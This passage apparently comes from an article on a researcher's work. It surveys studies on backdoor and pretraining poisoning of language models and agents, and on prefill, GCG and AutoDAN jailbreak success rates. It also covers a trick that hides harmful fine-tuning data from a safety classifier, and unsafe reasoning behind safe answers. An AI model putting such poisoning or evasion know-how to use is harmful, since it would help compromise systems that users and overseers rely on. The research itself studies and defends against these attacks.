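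Clean training data can help a planted behaviour form as well as dilute it, so the number of poisoned examples is not always decisive. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which a model learned to answer in German under one condition. One 8-billion-parameter model barely learned this from 100,000 poisoned examples alone, but could learn it from 500 when clean examples were added. With few poisoned examples, however, too much clean data weakened the effect again.

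### Planted behaviour in agents

A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent because an agent can act on a computer as well as write text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pre-training data could make an agent run an attacker's command. Zhang, Rando and Carlini, all now at Anthropic, co-wrote the paper without Chi. The team trained models with up to 4 billion parameters, then put them through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

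The behaviour survived all three stages. In the most effective setup, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model ran the command in about half of all attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts. Success rose with model size, from 13% of prompts in the smallest model to 52% in the middle one. Planted documents in the style of the 2024 study worked on only about 3% of prompts in the largest model, so that study's results may understate how effective a different poisoning design can be.

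The agent study also shows that the figure of 250 documents does not apply to every attack. The attack failed completely in every model that Hu and colleagues tested with 250 documents, and 2,500 documents produced a success rate of at most 1.4% after all the training. Gibberish is simple to learn, and more specific actions seem to need more planted text. Because it is difficult to screen a huge dataset for every planted document, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run.

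### Teaching a model to start again

The second 2024 paper deals with harmful text that a model has already begun to write. A language model produces one token at a time, each based on everything before it, so an unsafe opening makes an unsafe continuation more likely. Attackers exploit this with a prefill, which is text they place at the start of the response for the model to continue, and a short phrase of agreement is often enough to produce a harmful response.

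*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a language model to recover after it has begun writing unsafe text. Chi is the second of seven authors, all affiliated with Meta. The model can produce a special reset token at any point in its response. The software running the model then discards everything before the token and returns only what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context, which may help it recognise what went wrong. A service that displays text as the model writes it would have to withdraw what the user had already seen.

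Training starts from prompts that each have a safe response and an unsafe one. The authors cut the unsafe response at random points until they find an opening that Llama Guard 2 labels as unsafe. They then fine-tune the model to follow that opening with the reset token and the safe response. Write $x$ for the prompt, $u$ for the unsafe opening, $r$ for the reset token and $y^+$ for the safe response. Training minimises the average of:

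$$-\log p(r, y^+ \mid x, u) - \log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first term trains the model to recover after an unsafe opening, and the second trains it to answer safely from the start. The unsafe opening appears only as text the model has already written, so this step does not train the model to produce it.

Fine-tuning alone had little effect, because the models rarely used the reset token. On test prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B reset in only 0.2% of responses. Adding DPO raised this to 50%. In one kind of DPO training pair, the model learns to prefer an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer over the complete unsafe answer. In the other, which discourages needless resets, it learns to prefer a safe answer over one that starts safely, resets and turns unsafe.

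### Effects on safety, helpfulness and speed

The authors tested the method on Llama 3 8B and on Google's smaller Gemma 2 2B, starting from versions without any previous safety training. The comparison models had the same fine-tuning and DPO data but no backtracking. Llama Guard 2 graded the responses to 1,033 harmful prompts, and MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions scored out of 10, measured helpfulness:

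| Model | Unsafe responses | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary training | 5.2% | 6.68 |
| Llama, backtracking | 1.5% | 7.12 |
| Gemma, ordinary training | 10.8% | 5.20 |
| Gemma, backtracking | 6.1% | 4.96 |

The abstract describes the Llama model as four times safer, with a fall from 6.1% to 1.5%, but the results table supports a reduction of about three and a half times. Helpfulness rose for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma. The paper does not test overrefusal directly, so it is unclear how the models treat harmless requests that sound dangerous. Using Llama Guard 2 both to prepare the training data and to grade the results may favour models that have learned that classifier's particular judgements.

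The benefit was larger when the models generated text with some randomness, as deployed assistants often do. Over ten attempts at each harmful prompt, the ordinary Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of the prompts, compared with 16% for the backtracking model.

Resets slowed responses, and some followed text that was already safe. On the harmful prompts, users would wait about a second longer for the first word of the final answer, and the system produced about 12% less usable text per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown while keeping safety similar. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset, so the slowdown was negligible.

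### Resistance to attack

Backtracking also helped against deliberate attacks, although the training data contained none. The figures below are the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | Llama, ordinary | Llama, backtracking | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| GCG, which adds optimised nonsense to the prompt | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
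| AutoDAN, which rewrites the prompt in fluent language | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| A version of GCG designed to prevent resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |

The method worked best against prefills, which closely resemble the unsafe openings in its training data. AutoDAN's long role-play prompts looked much less like that data and succeeded more often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the models were still far from adequately protected. They also assume in their tests that the attacker cannot block the reset token directly, but anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can block it or read the discarded text.

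### Later approaches to recovery

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model identifies the type of violation and goes back a chosen number of tokens. It keeps the earlier text because discarding the whole response is wasteful when only the last part is unsafe.

In *Self-ReSET*, a separate team, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), extended recovery to models that reason at length before they answer. They share the aim of the backtracking paper but object to its fixed training examples, arguing that a model trained on prepared unsafe openings learns to recover from those but not from the different mistakes it makes itself. The AutoDAN results are consistent with this argument.

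Their method uses a safety classifier to find where the model's own reasoning becomes unsafe. They save the reasoning up to that point, have the model continue from it, and use reinforcement learning to reward a safe final answer. As the model changes, its new mistakes replace old ones in the training set. The method uses no reset token, and the unsafe reasoning stays in place while the model recovers.

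On one set of disguised harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave safe answers 91% of the time after this training, compared with 71% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 75% after RECAP, a later method from Chi and colleagues that also trains recovery. Dongcheng Zhang and colleagues did not include the 2024 backtracking method in their comparison, so their criticism of it remains untested. When an attacker supplied reasoning that gradually made a harmful request seem acceptable, the model trained with their method recovered only 23.5% of the time.

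## Safety training for reasoning models and the move to OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples can be enough to weaken the refusals it learned in safety training. One defence is to run a safety classifier over the data and remove whatever it flags. But a classifier that judges each example as a whole can miss a harmful passage surrounded by harmless text. When researchers added a misleading ending to a set of harmful responses, the share that IBM's Granite Guardian classifier missed rose from 3% to 34%.

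That test comes from *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), by ShengYun Peng, Pin-Yu Chen, Chi, Seongmin Lee and Duen Horng Chau. Their method applies the classifier repeatedly over the course of a training response, so that each stretch of text gets its own probability of being safe. The model learns to imitate the text where that probability is high, and training keeps its predictions close to those it made before fine-tuning where the probability is low. The method outperformed the best earlier defence by 20.41%. Chi also co-wrote *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024), on the same problem in models that work in several languages.

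### How the first words of reasoning steer a model

Peng and Chau, both of Georgia Tech, worked with Chi again on *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, which first appeared in October 2025. On the August 2026 version, Chi is one of two corresponding authors and the last of nine authors, a position that often goes to a project's senior researcher. The paper is about reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before their final answer.

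Peng and colleagues first tested what happens when a model has to continue reasoning that another model began. They used StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts, and inserted the first 200 words of another model's chain of thought. GPT-4o then judged whether each final answer was safe. Five of the models were versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The sixth, Qwen3-4B, had different training. The table gives the percentage of safe answers:

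| Model | Own reasoning | Started by Qwen 1.5B | Started by Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 |
| Qwen 7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| Llama 8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| Qwen 14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

The models largely followed whatever reasoning they were given. An opening from the weakest model halved the safety of the 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-4B became less safe even with an opening from the safest DeepSeek model, probably because it was already much safer than that model.

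The paper reports that openings from the 32B model raised the safety of the other four DeepSeek models by 91.7%. This figure is the average of the four models' percentage increases, and most of it comes from the smallest model, whose score rose 265%, from 14.01 to 51.12. The 14B model's score rose only 2%. Without the smallest model, the average increase is about 34%. Across all four models, the mean gain is about 20 percentage points.

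The same pattern was weaker in mathematics. With openings from the 1.5B model, the 32B model's accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell from 89.8% to 82.8%, but the Llama model's fell by only one point. Openings also affected overrefusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Qwen3-4B gave helpful answers to 84.0% of prompts on its own and 93.2% after an opening from the 32B model.

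Peng and colleagues attribute the weakness to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model begins its own reasoning and is rewarded for a good final answer. The model therefore gets little practice recovering from a bad start it didn't write.

### How RECAP trains recovery

Their method, RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), starts the model's response in some training examples with misleading reasoning. This prefill is unsafe reasoning for harmful prompts and reasoning that leans towards refusal for harmless ones. The model continues from the prefill and is rewarded only for its final answer. If it follows the prefill, it will help with a dangerous request or refuse a harmless one, and score badly in both cases.

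The unsafe prefills came from the 7B Qwen model, which had little safety training. For each harmful prompt, the team sampled five chains of thought and kept one that Llama Guard labelled unsafe. If there were none, they kept the one Llama Guard scored as least likely to be safe. For the refusing prefills, they fine-tuned the same model on safety data until it refused many harmless requests, then collected its reasoning.

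RECAP runs on DAPO, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the model writes a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, and the algorithm compares their rewards. The advantage of rollout $i$, with reward $R_i$, is:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, which was 16 in the experiments. In a smaller group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the tokens in the first and last rollouts more likely and those in the middle two less likely. If all four had earned 1, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. DAPO therefore discards prompts on which the rollouts all fail or all do well.

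The algorithm also limits the size of each change. It stops raising a token's probability at 1.28 times the old value and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. RECAP applies these updates only to tokens after the prefill, because the model did not write the prefill.

The team trained DeepSeek's Llama 8B and Qwen 14B models on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful ones, 1,000 harmless ones likely to be refused by mistake, and 3,000 mathematics problems. They added 500-word prefills to half of the harmful and harmless prompts, but not to the mathematics problems. A Granite Guardian model scored the safety of answers to harmful prompts, a small Llama model graded the helpfulness of answers to harmless ones, and the reward for mathematics depended on whether the answer was correct.

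### Results

The main comparison is with a model that had the same prompts and the same DAPO training but no prefills. These are the percentages for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test | What it measures | Original | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Safe answers to harmful prompts | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 |
| StrongREJECT with prefill | The same, after an unsafe start | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 |
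| WildJailbreak | Safe answers to disguised requests | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 |
| Fortress | Safe answers to expert-written attacks | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 |
| XSTest | Helpful answers to harmless prompts | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 |
| MATH500 | Correct answers | 81.00 | 82.20 | 83.60 |
| GSM8K | Correct answers | 90.32 | 93.71 | 93.72 |
| AIME 2024 | Problems solved within 16 attempts | 70.00 | 66.67 | 70.00 |

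Ordinary DAPO made the model much safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. RECAP made it safer still without that side effect. Although RECAP trained the model with prefills, the improvement also appeared on the WildJailbreak and Fortress tests, which used none. RECAP did not harm performance on mathematics, but its small gains over DAPO mean little. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the difference is one problem.

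The 14B model benefited less evenly. RECAP tied with DAPO on XSTest and on StrongREJECT without prefills, where DAPO already scored 99.04%. RECAP did much better than DAPO on StrongREJECT with prefills (98.08% against 80.51%) and on both sets of attacks.

Across the two models, the paper reports average relative gains over DAPO of 12.3% on direct harmful prompts, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on helpfulness, or about 10, 15 and 6 percentage points.

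The chains of thought suggest how the training works. On WildJailbreak, the RECAP model stopped to reconsider in 74.2% of its responses, compared with 43.9% for the DAPO model. One Fortress prompt used unusual characters to hide a request for designs for bump stocks, which make semi-automatic rifles fire faster. Both models decoded the request. The DAPO model continued towards helping, but the RECAP model noted that such designs could be illegal and changed course.

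Peng and colleagues say the two methods produce comparable amounts of text. That holds for most of their tests, but on StrongREJECT the 14B model produced nearly 50% more text after RECAP than after DAPO, at about 554 tokens per response compared with 371. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it produced a fifth less after RECAP.

### Why the prefills must be unsafe, and only some of the time

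Further experiments on the 8B model used only the 2,000 harmful and harmless prompts and varied the share of harmful prompts that had prefills. With prefills on half of the harmful prompts, the model gave safe answers to 79.25% of WildJailbreak. This rose to 85.79% with prefills on three quarters of them, then fell to 80.40% with prefills on all. The score on StrongREJECT with prefills kept rising, to 97.44%. A model trained with a prefill on every harmful prompt gets better at recovering from unsafe openings but gets no practice at writing safe openings itself. More prefills also made the model less helpful on harmless prompts, and the team settled on half as a compromise.

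Training with safe prefills worked less well than training with none. The WildJailbreak score was 33.85% with safe prefills, 63.40% without prefills and 89.50% with unsafe ones. When the reasoning already points to a refusal, the model can earn a high reward by continuing it, without learning to correct itself. The advantage formula also suggests a problem with safe prefills. If nearly every rollout is safe, the rewards barely differ, and DAPO may discard the prompt.

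The length of the unsafe reasoning also affected the results. Increasing it from 100 to 500 words raised the WildJailbreak score from 73.85% to 83.71%. At 700 words, the score fell to 80.55%, and helpfulness on XSTest dropped by more than four points.

### Attacks and limits

RECAP remained mostly safe in tests designed to defeat it. When the testers replaced the 8B model's entire chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, 98.08% of its answers were still safe, compared with 70.29% for DAPO. After three rounds of resetting the model and reinserting the unsafe opening, the figures were 97.44% and 69.65%. Attacks on the prompt were more successful. Across five kinds absent from training, RECAP's answers were safe 79% to 88% of the time, and DAPO's 52% to 71%. Chi's earlier backtracking method, also tested in the paper, scored only 67.51% on StrongREJECT with prefills.

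The largest model the team trained has 14 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems. Both main models started with weak safety training, which left a lot of room for improvement. The result on Qwen3-4B is somewhat reassuring because that model was already fairly safe, and it still scored 90.65% on WildJailbreak with RECAP, compared with 80.72% with DAPO. RECAP did about as well with prefills from a small Llama model, so it does not depend on one family of models to write them.

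Most of the safety scores also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. To check its grading, the team had three people grade 250 responses. These graders rated 82.0% of DAPO's answers and 92.8% of RECAP's as safe, almost the same as GPT-4o's 82.4% and 93.6%, so GPT-4o's grading is unlikely to have created RECAP's advantage over DAPO. However, GPT-4o graded only the final answers, and a criticism from September 2026 concerns the reasoning that precedes them.

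### Replications and criticism

Two other groups retrained models with RECAP in 2026 and compared it with their own methods. Both found that it worked, but less consistently than the original results suggest.

Dongcheng Zhang and colleagues, who developed Self-ReSET, tested RECAP on three models. On DeepSeek's Llama 8B, RECAP beat DAPO on all four sets of jailbreaks, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. The original paper had found gains of 16 and 18 points on its two sets. Part of the difference may come from the training data, because Zhang's team drew some of their prompts from WildJailbreak's training set and their DAPO model already scored 87.8% on that test. On Qwen3-8B, RECAP did slightly worse than DAPO on all four sets. Zhang's team blames RECAP's fixed prefills, and raises the same objection to backtracking. The original paper's gain on Qwen3-4B is evidence against a general failure on Qwen3 models,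 though it came from a smaller model and different training data.

RECAP can make a model's answers safe without making all of its reasoning safe. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) retrained two DeepSeek models with RECAP on 2,000 prompts and attacked them with unsafe prefills. The method's main result held up, with about 99% of final answers safe in both models, up from 88% and 54% before training. But the reasoning and the answer did not match in 29% of the 8B model's responses and 19% of the 14B model's. Since almost all the answers were safe, nearly all of these mismatches must have been unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer.

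Zhou and colleagues blame the reward, which does not depend on the reasoning. Their alternative, SARA, keeps RECAP's prefills but bases half of the reward on the chain of thought, with more for recognising the harm early. SARA cut mismatches to about 15% in both models, but the safety of final answers fell slightly, to 97.4% and 95.9%. Without prefills, the two methods performed similarly, with RECAP slightly more consistent on the larger model and SARA on the smaller.

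Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive", which goes further than their evidence. Their measure would give the same result for a model that follows a planted opening but refuses at the end as for one that hides its aims. The practical harm depends on who can read the reasoning. If a company hides it, users see only the safe answer, but anyone running an open model can read dangerous details in the chain of thought. Rewarding safe-looking reasoning is also risky, because earlier research cited by Zhou and colleagues found that it can lead models to obscure what they are doing. RECAP avoids rewarding it directly by scoring only the answer.

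### From Meta to OpenAI

The August 2026 version of the RECAP paper gives an OpenAI email address for Chi. This is strong evidence that Chi moved to OpenAI, but no public statement from Chi or the company appears to confirm it. The same version still lists Chi under Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI division that Meta set up in mid-2025, because Chi did the work there.

Chi's start date, team and duties at OpenAI do not appear to be public. The Meta Superintelligence Labs affiliation suggests that Chi was still at Meta in the second half of 2025, and the OpenAI address shows that they had very probably moved by 31 August 2026. Chi's Hugging Face profile lists them as a member of Meta's Llama organisation, but it may be out of date.

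Chi does not appear to have published any views on AI risk outside the dissertation and joint papers. Chi's Hugging Face profile lists no research interests and no models or datasets of Chi's own.
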